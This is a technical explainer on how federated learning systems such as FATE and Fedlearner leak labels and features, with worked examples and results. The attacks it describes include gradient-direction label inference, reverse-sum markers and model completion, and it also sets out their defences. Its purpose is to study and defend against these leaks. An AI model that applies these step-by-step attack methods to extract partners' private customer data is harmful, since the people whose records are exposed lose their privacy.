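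In horizontal training, companies can use Paillier to hide their updates from the server, instead of the masks that FATE uses in secure aggregation. The companies share one key pair, the server adds up the encrypted updates, and each company decrypts the total. The server learns nothing, not even the sum, which masks would reveal to it. But every company has the private key, so if the server passes one company's encrypted update to another, the second company can decrypt it.

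*BatchCrypt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) measured how much encryption slows training in FATE, using nine participants in data centres on three continents. Encryption made each training step between 96 and 154 times as long for three neural networks. For the largest network, a step took almost two and a half hours. Participants spent about 80% of the time encrypting and decrypting, and less than 0.5% on the training itself. Contacts at WeBank, which developed FATE, told the researchers that encrypting gradients was impractical for most of the bank's federated applications. Those applications ran without it and were limited to less sensitive cases, such as training between departments or with trusted partners.

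Much of the cost is waste. A number in an update takes 32 bits, but Paillier with a 2,048-bit key spends the same effort on it as on a number of up to 2,048 bits. BatchCrypt rounds the numbers in an update to a few bits each and packs many of them into one long number before encrypting it. In decimal digits, with three digits for each value:

| | Values | Packed |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 12, 5, 30 | 012 005 030 |
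| Company B | 7, 11, 20 | 007 011 020 |
| Sum | 19, 16, 50 | 019 016 050 |

One encrypted addition replaces three separate ones. The spare digits keep a large sum from overflowing into the next value. Real updates also include negative numbers, so BatchCrypt reserves extra bits for the sign. It limits unusually large values before rounding.

This made training 23 to 93 times as fast as with FATE's standard encryption and cut the data sent by a factor of 66 to 101, with an accuracy loss of less than 1%. Training would still take roughly two to four times as long as without encryption. *FLASHE* (2021) is no more than 6% slower than unencrypted training because it gives up public-key encryption. The companies all share a secret key, so they don't need a scheme that lets outsiders encrypt.

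Packing is harder to use in vertical logistic regression because the shop has to multiply Ana's encrypted error by her number of returned orders, and Dora's by hers. If the shop packed the errors into one number, any multiplication would scale them all by the same amount.

### What joint predictions reveal

After training, the bank uses the model to score new loan applicants, and the shop supplies its partial score for each. Suppose the bank receives a probability of 0.599 for Dora. Reversing the logistic formula gives the total score:

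ln(0.599 / 0.401) ≈ 0.4

The bank's own score for Dora is −0.5, so the shop's must be 0.9. If the bank knows that the shop's parameter is 0.3, it can calculate that Dora returned three orders. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (2020) described this attack and showed that it recovers a single unknown feature exactly.

With more features, one prediction gives one equation with several unknowns, which many combinations satisfy. But a model that chooses between k outcomes returns a probability for each, which gives the bank k − 1 equations. In *Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction*, Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags (2022) could therefore recover up to k − 1 features exactly, or up to ten per record on a dataset with 11 outcomes. When there were more unknown features than this, they could only estimate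 them, and the estimates grew worse as the number of unknown features rose. Features strongly related to the attacker's own data were easier to estimate.

The bank isn't supposed to know the shop's parameters, but it has ways of finding them:

- **Asking for predictions.** Li and colleagues report that the passive party in FATE sends its partial score unencrypted at this stage. An attacker that can choose the passive party's input values needs only one more query than there are features to calculate all the parameters.
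- **Using people it knows.** The bank could ask a few employees who are also customers of the shop for their shop data. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on logistic regression, fewer than ten known records were enough for a satisfactory attack.
- **Guessing the direction.** *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) shows that in certain cases it is enough to know whether each parameter is positive or negative. A bank could often guess that more returned orders mean more risk.

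Encryption can't prevent any of this, because the leak comes from the prediction itself, which the bank is entitled to see. Private set intersection doesn't help either, since the bank has to know which customer it is scoring. Jiang and colleagues also tried training with differential privacy. A weak guarantee (ε = 10) didn't stop the attack, and a stronger one made the model less accurate. This is expected, because the guarantee covers only people in the training data, and the attack targets new applicants.

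Changing the output worked better. Adding moderate random noise to the probabilities reduced the leak but slightly lowered accuracy. Returning only the predicted outcome, "overdue" or "not overdue", made the attack much less accurate without affecting the model's accuracy. That would suit a shop deciding whether to block a payment. A bank that sets interest rates by risk needs the probability, and would have to agree with the shop on how coarsely to round it and how many predictions the bank may request.

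## Encrypted tree training: SecureBoost in FATE

Logistic regression adds the same amount to the score for every returned order, whether it is a customer's second or twentieth. A decision tree can instead split customers by whether they returned five or more orders, then apply a different test to each group. A boosted tree model adds up the results of many such trees.

This suits lending, where risk often depends on thresholds and combinations of features. In slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Li, Xie and colleagues list credit risk assessment and pricing among the uses of boosted trees. A lender can also trace a decision through the tree's questions, which helps it explain a refusal.

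FATE trains boosted trees across companies with SecureBoost, which Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2019) designed partly at WeBank. SecureBoost needs no coordinator because the active party holds the private key.

### How a tree chooses a question

SecureBoost follows XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. XGBoost calculates two numbers for each customer from the current predicted probability p and the label y (1 for an overdue loan):

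g = p − y
h = p × (1 − p)

The first number, g, is the prediction error, as in logistic regression. The second, h, measures how much the probability changes when the score changes. If training starts with p = 0.5 for everyone, Ben has g = −0.5, the other three customers have g = +0.5, and h is 0.25 for all four.

To compare possible questions, XGBoost adds up g and h in the groups that each question would create. If G and H are the sums for the whole group, and L and R mark the two sides, the gain from a split is

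½ × [G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − G² / (H + λ)] − γ

The constants λ and γ help keep the tree from fitting a few customers too closely. The gain is large when errors within each side of the split have the same sign, so questions that separate late payers from everyone else tend to score higher.

Trying every possible threshold would take too long, so the program first sorts the values of a feature into bins. For the shop's returned orders, these might be:

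| Returned orders | Customers | Sum of g | Sum of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Ana, Chen | +1.0 | 0.50 |
| 2–4 | Dora | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 or more | Ben | −0.5 | 0.25 |

With λ = 1 and γ = 0, splitting after the first bin gives a gain of 0.08, and splitting after the second gives 0.49. The tree should therefore split on whether a customer returned five or more orders.

Each final group, or leaf, then gets a value of −G / (H + λ), which is +0.4 for Ben and −0.86 for the others. With a learning rate of 0.3, Ben's predicted probability rises to 0.53 and the others' probabilities fall to 0.44. The next tree starts from the new errors.

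### One split under encryption

The shop can't receive g, because its sign reveals the label. SecureBoost therefore divides the work as follows:

1. The bank calculates g and h for each customer, encrypts them with Paillier encryption and sends them to the shop.
2. The shop sorts the customers into bins for each of its features. It adds up the encrypted values in each bin and returns the sums, with codes in place of the feature names and thresholds.
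3. The bank decrypts the sums and calculates the gain for every possible split, including those on its own features. It picks the best one.
4. If the best split belongs to the shop, the bank sends back its code. The shop stores the threshold in a private table and tells the bank which customers go to each side.
5. The companies repeat this for each new group until the tree reaches its maximum depth.

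(Ben also has the lowest income, so the bank's own data would separate Ben equally well. Suppose the bank picks the shop's split.)

The bank calculates the probabilities on unencrypted data, so SecureBoost doesn't need the approximation that FATE uses in its coordinator-based logistic regression. Cheng and colleagues prove that SecureBoost builds the same model as XGBoost would on the pooled data, given the same settings and starting values.

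To score a new applicant, the bank follows the tree from the top. Whenever it reaches one of the shop's questions, it asks the shop which way the applicant goes. The shop does not reveal its thresholds, so lenders lose some of the transparency they value, because a bank that has to explain a refusal may not know what the shop's question was.

### How the sums reveal the order of the shop's customers

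In SecureBoost, the active party learns which customers fall on each side of every chosen split, as well as the sums for all the splits it did not choose. Cheng and colleagues claim in their abstract that SecureBoost reveals no information about any company's private data, but their security discussion is more cautious.

Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos (2020), in *Mitigating Leakage in Federated Learning with Trusted Hardware*, show what an honest-but-curious active party can do with those extra sums. In their example, the passive party has one feature with values of 20, 30 and 15 for three records. The active party knows their gradients: −1, 0.6 and 0.2. It decrypts these sums:

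| Possible split | Sum below the threshold | Sum above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Between 15 and 20 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Between 20 and 30 | −0.8 | 0.6 |

The active party doesn't see the thresholds, but only the third record has a gradient of 0.2, so that record must have the lowest feature value. Only the second has a gradient of 0.6, so it must have the highest, and the active party now knows the order of all three.

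An attacker who knows roughly how the values are distributed can turn this order into estimates. If public statistics show that the youngest tenth of borrowers are under 30, the first tenth of the sorted records probably are too. Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos tested this on a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, assuming the attacker knew the distribution in steps of 10%. The attacker guessed 78% of ages to within two years and 81% of salaries to within $1,000. Almost all age guesses were within five years, and almost all salary guesses were within $2,000. An attacker who knew only the lowest and highest values did better than random guessing but could not estimate individual values accurately.

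These figures show how useful the order is, but recovering it is harder with 150,000 records than with three. In the three-record example, every combination of −1, 0.6 and 0.2 has a different sum, but in a large bin a huge number of combinations can produce the same sum. In the first tree, all customers with the same label also have the same gradient, so a bin's sum reveals only how many of its customers are late payers. Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos illustrate the matching only with their three records.

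### Markers in the padding

Weng and colleagues' reverse sum attack gets around this problem. The active party hides a marker in each gradient before encrypting it, so it can tell which customers' gradients each sum includes.

A gradient takes up 64 bits, but the encryption in their example works on 1,024-bit numbers. The software normally fills the other 960 bits with zeros. Suppose the bank instead writes 0001 there for Ana, 0010 for Ben, 0100 for Chen and 1000 for Dora. The shop adds up the numbers as usual. The bank then decrypts the first bin's sum and finds that it ends in 0101, so the bin contains Ana and Chen. The markers sit in the least significant digits, so they barely affect the choice of splits.

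The padding has room for only a limited number of such markers. To cover more customers, Weng and colleagues let several share a position and added random numbers to tell them apart. They tested the attack on FATE's implementation, using 30,000 credit card records with 80% of them for training:

- With the simplest markers, the attacker correctly placed all 1,860 marked customers in their bins, for each of the shop's ten features.
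- With more customers marked, it placed up to about 3,150 for a single feature, but fewer than half of its attempts succeeded.

The 1,860 customers are about 8% of the training set. The bank sends new gradients for every tree, so it could mark different customers each time and cover the whole training set in 13 trees.

A customer's bin does not by itself reveal the customer's value, but a bank that knows the shop's data for a few customers can work out where the bins begin and end. With 40 known customers, the attacker correctly identified more than half of the bins for every feature, and with 320 it identified all of them.

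Weng and colleagues also trained a model on the bank's real data and the stolen bins, and it was 81.23% accurate, the same as the original model. They consider this evidence of the data's commercial value, but the test is weak. A tree uses only the bin a value falls in, so matching results are unsurprising. The score is also easy to approach on this dataset, since a first tree in Cheng and colleagues' experiments was already 78% accurate without identifying any late payers.

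### Whether the attacker is still honest-but-curious

Weng and colleagues describe their attacker as semi-honest because it completes the training without disrupting it, but elsewhere in the same paper they call it malicious. "Malicious" fits better, because a bank that replaces zeros with markers departs from the protocol to learn more.

FATE's security claims cover only honest-but-curious parties. Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos's attack works under that assumption, so it contradicts the claim that nothing leaks. The reverse sum attack requires a party to go beyond honest-but-curious behavior, so it does not contradict that claim.

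The shop would struggle to tell which gradients contain markers, because it sees only encrypted numbers, which look the same with or without a marker. A contract could forbid markers, but the shop can't inspect the gradients for them without also seeing the labels.

### Hiding the sums from the bank

Both attacks require the active party to decrypt the sum for every bin. Cheng and colleagues suggest comparing the splits with secure multi-party computation, in which the companies calculate jointly on data that neither can read. The active party would see only the best split from each company, but training would be much slower.

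Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos proposed using trusted execution environments (TEEs) instead, and built two versions on FATE with Intel's SGX. In one, both companies have a TEE. The shop's TEE decrypts the gradients and finds the shop's best split, and the bank's TEE compares that split with the bank's best.

In the other version, only the bank has a TEE. The bank adds a random number to each gradient. The shop adds up these masked gradients and encrypts the sums so that only the bank's TEE can read them. The TEE removes the random numbers and tells the bank which split is best.

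| Method | Computing time, 100,000 records | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBoost with a 2,048-bit key | 1,697 s | 307 MB |
| TEE at both companies | 314 s | 9 MB |
| TEE at the active party only | 323 s | 33 MB |

In tests, the TEE versions were 1.2 to 5.4 times as fast as SecureBoost and sent a fifth to a forty-ninth as much data. They are faster because they replace Paillier with much simpler encryption. Markers would also be useless because the bank never sees the sums.

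In the version with a single TEE, the bank has physical access to the machine that is supposed to keep the shop's data from it. Researchers have since used this kind of access to break SGX, by attaching a device to the memory. In both versions, the bank still learns which customers fall on each side of the chosen splits.

### How the shop can infer labels

SecureBoost also leaks information in the other direction. To add up the right gradients, the shop has to know which customers are in each group the tree is about to split, and it knows how its own splits divide them. Customers in the same leaf tend to have the same label because training selects splits that separate the labels, so these groupings give the shop clues about the labels.

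In the four-customer example, the shop learns that its split put Ben on one side and everyone else on the other. It doesn't see the labels, but most people repay their loans, so it can guess that Ben is the late payer.

Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Label Leakage in Tree-Based Vertical Federated Learning*, turned this into an attack called ID2Graph, in which the passive party follows the protocol:

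1. It draws a network in which each customer is a point, and links customers who share a leaf. Links from later trees count for less, because later trees contain less information about the labels.
2. It uses a standard algorithm to find communities, which are groups of customers with many links among themselves.
3. It sorts the customers into as many clusters as there are labels, using both the communities and its own features.

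Takahashi and colleagues measured how well the clusters matched the true labels on a scale called V-measure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The attacker had half the features. The models had five trees with a maximum depth of six. These are four of the nine datasets they tested with XGBoost:

| Dataset | Records | Labels | Clustering on the attacker's own features | ID2Graph |
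|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Phishing websites | 11,055 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Avila | 20,867 | 12 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Drive | 58,509 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

The attack beat clustering on all nine datasets but was far from perfect on most of them. Deeper trees usually leaked more, until the leaves became too small to show useful relationships. FATE 1.11 uses a default depth of three, which probably leaks less than the depth of six used in these tests.

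The clusters are also unlabeled, so the attacker still has to work out which one contains the late payers. Knowing whether one or two customers paid late, or comparing the sizes of the clusters, might be enough.

### Defences and what they cost

Cheng and colleagues expected the first tree to reveal the most, because its leaves separate the labels most clearly. They proposed that the active party train this tree using only its own features. The shop then joins from the second tree, when the errors correspond less closely to the labels.

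The method reduced AUC only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.842 on the 150,000-record credit dataset and from 0.770 to 0.768 on the 30,000-record dataset. The proof that it reduces leakage is less convincing, because it assumes equal numbers of customers with each label, and late payers are usually a small minority. Takahashi and colleagues add that the method relies on a large training set and shallow trees.

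Ren, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *SecureBoost Hyperparameter Tuning via Multi-Objective Federated Learning*, extended the idea. Some of them work at WeBank, and they demonstrated their own label attack on SecureBoost. It resembles ID2Graph but assumes that the passive party already knows one label in each cluster. They tested two defences:

- **More local trees.** The bank trains several trees alone before the shop joins. On 2,000 synthetic records, ten local trees reduced the leakage by 25.1% and the model's performance by 1.6%.
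- **A purity threshold.** Once nearly all customers in a group have the same label, the bank continues that branch of the tree alone. A lower threshold leaks less but makes the model less accurate.

Takahashi and colleagues' defence, ID-LMID, also restricts which groups the shop can see. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. For each side of a split, the bank takes every label and calculates

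share of the label on this side × ln(share on this side / share among all customers)

The bank adds up the results for each side and compares the larger total with a limit. In the example, a quarter of all customers are late payers. Ben's side contains only late payers, which gives ln(1/0.25) = 1.39, and the other side gives ln(1/0.75) = 0.29. With a limit of 1, the bank would reject the shop's split. It could still separate Ben using its own income data, without telling the shop who was in each group.

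In most tests, ID-LMID offered a better balance between accuracy and leakage than training the first tree locally or adding noise to the labels. A strict limit of 0.5 also cut the number of encrypted values the companies exchanged by about a third, because the shop took part in fewer splits. But the bank then uses less of the shop's data, which was the reason for working together. The method does worst when the bank has few useful features of its own.

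These defences all protect the bank's labels from the shop, but they do not stop the bank from recovering the order of the shop's data in the trees they train together.

### The recorded vulnerability, and what FATE has changed

FATE's tree code has also had a security flaw. According to NIST's *CVE-2020-25459* (2022), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the function `sync_tree` in versions 0.1 to 1.4.2 let attackers read sensitive information during joint training. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-25459* (2022), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 7.5 out of 10, which counts as high. Tenable's *CVE-2020-25459* (2022) links to a change in FATE's code as the reference.

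It isn't clear from these entries what leaked. The function is in the active party's code, and its name suggests it shares the finished tree with the other companies. If that tree included the leaf values, the passive party could have learned a lot about the labels. Cheng and colleagues show that, in the first tree, a leaf's value reveals what share of its customers have each label. If the starting probability is 0.5 and we ignore λ and the learning rate, a value of +2 means every customer in the leaf is a late payer, and −2 means none is.

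Updating FATE removes that flaw, but not the leaks that come from the protocol itself. Later versions have reduced some of them:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | Packs g and h into one encrypted number and compresses the sums |
| 1.8 | Gives the active party only anonymous information about which of its partner's features matter most |
| 1.11.2 | Adds local trees and the purity threshold |

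Packing works here because the shop only has to add the encrypted values. It is meant to save time, but it also uses some of the empty space where the reverse sum attack hides its markers. Weng and colleagues tested gradients that the software padded separately, so their results don't show whether the attack would work on packed gradients.

Some protections are off by default. One is the option to train the first tree on the active party's features alone, according to FATE's *Tree Models* documentation for version 1.11.

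FATE's *Hetero SecureBoost*, which covers version 2, still lists this option but doesn't mention a purity threshold. The active party still decrypts the sums for every bin. Companies can now choose between Paillier and OU (Okamoto–Uchiyama), another encryption scheme that allows addition. Neither prevents the attacks on the sums, because the active party has the key either way. The page nevertheless claims that companies can build a model together "without leaking privacy".

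FATE's documentation is more careful about leakage in horizontal training than in vertical training. In horizontal training, each company adds up its own gradients per bin, and the server combines these sums with secure aggregation. The documentation for version 1.11 justifies this step by warning that sums of g and h sometimes reveal features and labels. In vertical training, the active party sees such sums for its partner's features.

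### Fedlearner's tree model

Fedlearner's public documentation doesn't show whether its tree training follows the same protocol. The GitHub README names no model types, and CCZoo's guide covers only neural networks.

A company that wants to train trees with Fedlearner should therefore check in the source code which party decrypts the sums for each bin and whether the passive party receives the list of customers in each group. If the code works like SecureBoost on both points, the ordering attacks and ID2Graph should apply to it too.

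## Split neural networks: how Fedlearner's training can expose labels

FATE's logistic regression and SecureBoost keep the prediction errors encrypted while the passive party calculates with them. Fedlearner's documented model is a neural network split between two companies. In ordinary split training, the active party sends the passive party an unencrypted signal containing the prediction error for each customer.

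In the advertising case, a media platform is the passive party and a merchant is the active party. The merchant doesn't want to hand over its list of buyers, because the platform could use it to sell better-targeted adverts to the merchant's rivals.

### One training step

The platform's lower layers produce an embedding for each user, a short list of numbers (two in this example). The merchant's part is a single layer that multiplies the two numbers by its parameters, w = (0.6, 0.8), adds the results, subtracts 3 and turns the score into a probability with the logistic function.

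| User | Embedding | Score | Predicted probability | Bought? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | (0.5, −0.3) | −2.94 | 0.05 | yes |
| Jon | (−0.3, 0.3) | −2.94 | 0.05 | no |

The companies have already matched their records, so both know which user each row belongs to. The merchant receives the embeddings, compares its predictions with the labels and returns the gradient for each user's embedding. The gradient shows how the merchant's measure of error would change if each number in the embedding rose slightly.

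As in logistic regression, the slope of the error measure with respect to the score is p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a buyer and 0 for anyone else. The score rises by 0.6 when the first number in the embedding rises by one, and by 0.8 when the second does. The gradient is therefore

g = (p − y) × w

For Ida, this is −0.95 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.57, −0.76). For Jon, it is 0.05 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.03, 0.04). A gradient's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which gives 0.95 for Ida and 0.05 for Jon. Ida's gradient is 19 times as long as Jon's and points the opposite way.

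The merchant can't hide this by averaging the gradients, because the platform needs to combine each user's gradient with that user's own data to learn. If the platform received only the average of the two, (−0.27, −0.36), it would push both embeddings in the same direction.

### Reading labels from length and direction

Oscar Li, Jiankai Sun and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, turned both differences into attacks in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022. The attacker is honest-but-curious and does all the extra work on its own computers, so the merchant would not notice. The researchers tested the attacks on two public advertising datasets, Criteo and Avazu, and on ISIC, a collection of skin images where the label is whether a patient has cancer. They measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that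 the attack ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer.

The first attack ranks users by the length of their gradients. On Criteo, its AUC was consistently above 0.9 over the first 500 training steps. A real merchant's part of the network has several layers, so w differs from user to user, but the length of w doesn't depend on the label and was similar for buyers and non-buyers. The size of the error therefore determines the ranking. Buyers usually have larger errors because even interested people buy only some of the time, so the model rarely gives anyone a high probability.

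A gradient's length is an imperfect clue to the label. At a predicted probability of 0.5, buyers and non-buyers have gradients of the same length, and at 0.8 a non-buyer's gradient is longer than a buyer's.

The second attack avoids this problem by using the gradient's direction. A probability always lies between 0 and 1, so p − y is negative for every buyer and positive for everyone else, however good or bad the prediction. In a batch of 100 users with five buyers, a non-buyer's gradient points roughly the same way as 94 others, while a buyer's matches only four. The platform only has to know that buyers are the minority, and Li, Sun and colleagues note that conversion rates are rarely above 30%.

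For the test, the researchers made the attacker slightly stronger by giving it the true gradient of one buyer in each batch. The attack then separated buyers from non-buyers perfectly, with an AUC of 1. It relies on w pointing in broadly the same direction for all users, which held throughout the training runs. The researchers attribute this to common types of artificial neuron whose output never falls when their input rises.

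The gradients that the passive party passed back to its first layer also revealed the labels. Giving the platform fewer layers would therefore not solve the problem.

If the merchant has no layers of its own and only adds up scores, the leak is even simpler. Suppose the model predicts which of three products a user will buy, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the user buys the second. The gradient for the scores is (0.2, −0.5, 0.3), and the only negative number marks the label. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of up to 100% for this attack.

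Stolen labels would also defeat ByteDance's proposal for hiding which customers two companies share.

### Adding noise to the gradients

The merchant can add random noise to each gradient before sending it. If the noise averages to zero, the platform's adjustments are still right on average, though training is slower.

The obvious method, adding the same amount of noise in every direction, wastes most of the noise. On ISIC, each gradient has 1,600 numbers. Li, Sun and colleagues added noise more than four times as long as the longest gradient in the batch, and the direction attack still had an AUC above 0.9. Along the one line that separates the labels, noise of that size has a standard deviation of only about 11% of the longest gradient's length, because it is spread over 1,600 directions.

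Their simple alternative, max_norm, puts all the noise along that line. It randomly stretches, shrinks or flips each gradient so that its expected squared length equals the squared length of the longest gradient in the batch. Jon's gradient becomes a random value with a standard deviation of 0.95 and is almost as likely to point in Ida's direction as in its original one. Ida's gradient gets no noise because it is already the longest.

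This worked well against both attacks, but in the example it could fail if every prediction in the batch were close to 5%. All the buyers' gradients would then stay near 0.95 while the non-buyers' would be scattered, so a platform could pick out the buyers by looking for the tight cluster. Li, Sun and colleagues warn that unknown attacks may break max_norm.

Their main proposal, Marvell, looks for the noise that works best against any attacker, not just these two. The merchant sets a noise budget, and Marvell chooses the noise for buyers and non-buyers separately to make the two groups look as similar as possible. It measures the remaining difference with a quantity K, the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If K is below 4, no attacker's AUC can exceed

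1/2 + √K/2 − K/8

A K of 1 limits the AUC to 0.875, and a K of 0.1 limits it to about 0.65. Marvell chooses the noise by assuming that the gradients in each group are normally distributed. Real gradients are only approximately normal, so the true K may be larger than calculated.

The budget is a number s times the squared distance between the average buyer's gradient and the average non-buyer's. In the example, this distance is 1. With s = 4, the merchant could add noise with a standard deviation of 2 along the line between the two averages, and the best attacker would then rank a buyer above a non-buyer 64% of the time. On ISIC, s = 4 reduced both attacks to about 0.5, no better than guessing. Across more than 20 training runs per method on each dataset, Marvell almost always leaked less than evenly spread noise for the same model quality. Sometimes max_norm did as well or better, but the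 merchant can't adjust its strength.

A gap remains because the merchant adds fresh noise in every step, so a platform that sees the same user many times can reduce the noise by averaging that user's gradients. If Ida's and Jon's gradients stayed the same for 16 passes over the data, the noise in the average would shrink from 2 to 0.5, and the attacker's AUC would rise from 0.64 to 0.92. Real gradients change as the model learns, but a buyer's error stays negative throughout. Li, Sun and colleagues leave it to future work whether a platform could combine old gradients in this way.

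### Labels in the platform's own embeddings

Adding noise to the gradients can't protect the embeddings, because the platform calculates the embeddings itself. Training pushes the embeddings of buyers and non-buyers in opposite directions, so after many steps the embeddings of users who are likely to buy end up close together.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning*, built an attack on this at ByteDance:

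1. The platform subtracts the average embedding of a batch from each user's embedding.
2. It finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most.
3. It measures how far each user lies from the average along that direction.
4. It splits the users into two clusters and labels the smaller one as buyers.

They tested the attack on Criteo's 45 million records, using a model with five layers at the platform and three at the merchant. Without any protection, the attack had an AUC of about 0.78. The AUC was still close to 0.75 with Marvell at s = 8, and also when the merchant used label differential privacy, which randomly changes some labels before training. At their setting of ε = 0.5, the simplest version of that method keeps a yes-or-no label unchanged only 62% of the time.

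This leak is weaker than the first one because the embeddings reveal who is likely to buy, whereas the direction of a gradient reveals who bought. Sun and colleagues found that the attack was never more accurate than the finished model is on new users. A merchant that helps a platform train useful layers can't entirely avoid this leak, just as SecureBoost's passive party could use ID2Graph to infer labels from the leaves of the trees. The platform can still use the embeddings to rank users by their interest in the merchant's products without asking the merchant.

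Sun and colleagues' defence trains the merchant's model to predict sales while also reducing the distance correlation between the embeddings and the labels, with a number α setting the weight of this second goal. Distance correlation measures how strongly two sets of numbers depend on each other, and it is zero only if they are independent. The merchant's gradients carry the effect of the second goal to the platform, whose software doesn't need to change.

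With α between 0.002 and 0.005, the attack fell to about 0.5 and the model's AUC hardly changed. Higher values made the model worse, especially if the merchant had only one layer:

| α | Model's AUC, merchant has one layer | Model's AUC, merchant has three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.777 | 0.778 |
| 0.005 | 0.776 | 0.777 |
| 0.02 | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| 0.03 | 0.708 | 0.752 |
| 0.04 | 0.585 | 0.715 |

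In the first row, a merchant with a single layer still got an AUC of 0.777 from the protected embeddings, so they must still contain the information about buyers, in a form that the clustering doesn't find. A platform that knew the labels of enough users might be able to train its own layer to extract it.

The method also requires a lot of computation for large batches, because it compares every user with every other. With the batches of 8,192 users in these tests, it makes about 67 million comparisons per step, although faster approximations exist.

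### Training a substitute for the merchant's layers

Jiang and colleagues describe a 2022 attack called model completion, in which the passive party takes part in training normally and keeps its trained lower layers. It then adds its own top layers and trains them on a small set of users whose labels it knows. The completed model predicts the labels of everyone else. In an active version, the passive party also replaces its normal training algorithm with a malicious one.

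The passive attack doesn't need to read the gradients, so encrypting the exchanged values doesn't stop it. Adding noise helps only if it keeps the lower layers from learning, which would also ruin the joint model. A platform could find known buyers among its own staff or among users who post about their purchases.

The attack depends heavily on those known labels. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a passive party that had none did no better than random guessing. They designed their own attack, label enumeration, for this case. The platform would proceed as follows:

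1. It clusters the users by its own data, with as many clusters as there are labels. Here there are two.
2. It lists every way of assigning labels to clusters. With two clusters, either the first contains the buyers or the second does.
3. For each assignment, it makes a copy of its starting layers, adds a made-up top layer and calculates the first adjustment that training would make.
4. It compares these adjustments with the first real adjustment, which it calculates from the merchant's gradients.
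5. It keeps the copy that matches best, trains it fully on the assumed labels and uses it to predict.

On a breast cancer dataset, the copy with the correct assignment had a similarity of 0.87 to the real adjustment, on a scale from −1 to 1, while the copy with the wrong assignment had a similarity of −0.70.

Ten labels would require 3.6 million copies, which Jiang and colleagues estimate would take about three years. They therefore handle two clusters at a time, which needs only 190 copies and took 82 minutes. These are their results for split networks:

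| Task | Labels | Joint model's accuracy | Accuracy of the clusters | Attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2 | 98.2% | 93.2% | 92.9% |
| Loan repayment | 2 | 93.3% | 93.5% | 94.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 3 | 96.0% | 93.0% | 98.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 5 | 93.0% | 91.2% | 88.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 94.7% | 88.7% | 82.8% |

The attacker's high success rates come mostly from its own data. It held 28 of the 30 features in the breast cancer test and 18 of the 28 rows of pixels in each digit image. In every test, the clusters it formed from that data alone already matched the labels well, and it needed the gradients only to work out which cluster had which label. The loan result is even weaker, because that dataset has roughly ten good payers for every bad one, so predicting that everybody repays would be right about 91% of the time.

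The attack on split networks also assumes that all the parameters in the active party's top layers start positive. Common software starts them with a mix of positive and negative values, so the attack would need changes to work against an ordinary setup.

Where the attack works, it tolerates noise well because it only has to find the best match among a few candidates. It stayed accurate even with noise strong enough to reduce the joint model's accuracy significantly. Sending only the largest numbers in each gradient changed the attack's accuracy little on the two tables of patient and customer data, but reduced it on the digits.

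Jiang and colleagues propose that the active party secretly swap the names of the labels before training. The attacker can then only guess the labels in the breast cancer data, unless it knows at least one patient's label. The swap doesn't help when one label is much rarer than the other, as in advertising, because the attacker can tell the clusters apart by their size.

### Comparing the defences

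The three studies tested the defences against different attacks. A dash means that none of them reported the combination.

| Defence | Length and direction of gradients | Clustering of embeddings | Label enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread noise | Direction attack still above 0.9 on ISIC | – | Attack stays accurate |
| max_norm | Works well, but without a guarantee | – | – |
| Marvell | About 0.5 on ISIC with s = 4 | About 0.75 on Criteo | – |
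| Label differential privacy | Effective, according to Sun and colleagues | About 0.75 on Criteo | – |
| Distance correlation | Needs Marvell as well | About 0.5 on Criteo | – |
| Swapped label names | – | – | Works only if labels are balanced and the attacker knows none |

The most complete protection in these tests combines Marvell with distance correlation. Sun and colleagues found that the pair blocked both the gradient attacks and the clustering, with almost no loss in the model's AUC at α = 0.002. But the same ByteDance group designed both defences and the attacks in that test. They also didn't try the combination against a platform with known labels, so a merchant can't tell from these results how well it resists model completion.

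### Recovering the platform's data from embeddings

The merchant can attack too, because it receives an embedding for every user. Suppose the platform's lower part is a single layer with two features, clicks and minutes watched:

first number = 2 × clicks + minutes
second number = clicks − minutes

A user with three clicks and four minutes has the embedding (10, −1). A merchant that knew the formulas could add the two numbers and divide by three to get the clicks, then subtract to get the minutes.

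The merchant doesn't normally know the platform's parameters, but it could assume that clicks are some multiple of the first number plus some multiple of the second. If it knew the clicks of two users, perhaps its own employees, it would have two equations and could solve for both multiples. It could then calculate the clicks of every other user. Real networks have more layers, so the merchant would need more known users and a model trained to translate embeddings back into features.

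Many networks make this harder by replacing negative numbers with zero, which would turn the embedding into (10, 0) and leave many possible combinations of clicks and minutes. An embedding with fewer numbers than the platform has features also can't determine all the features exactly. It may still determine the most important ones, since the lower layers learn to keep whatever helps predict a sale.

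Researchers showed in 2019 that embeddings can leak raw features. According to *Training on Fake Labels* (2024), that study also proposed a defence based on distance correlation, in which the platform reduces the dependence between the embeddings and its own features. ByteDance researchers published a defence against reconstruction in 2021. Using distance correlation to protect both the user's data and the label leaves the merchant with less to learn from, because the embeddings carry less information about either.

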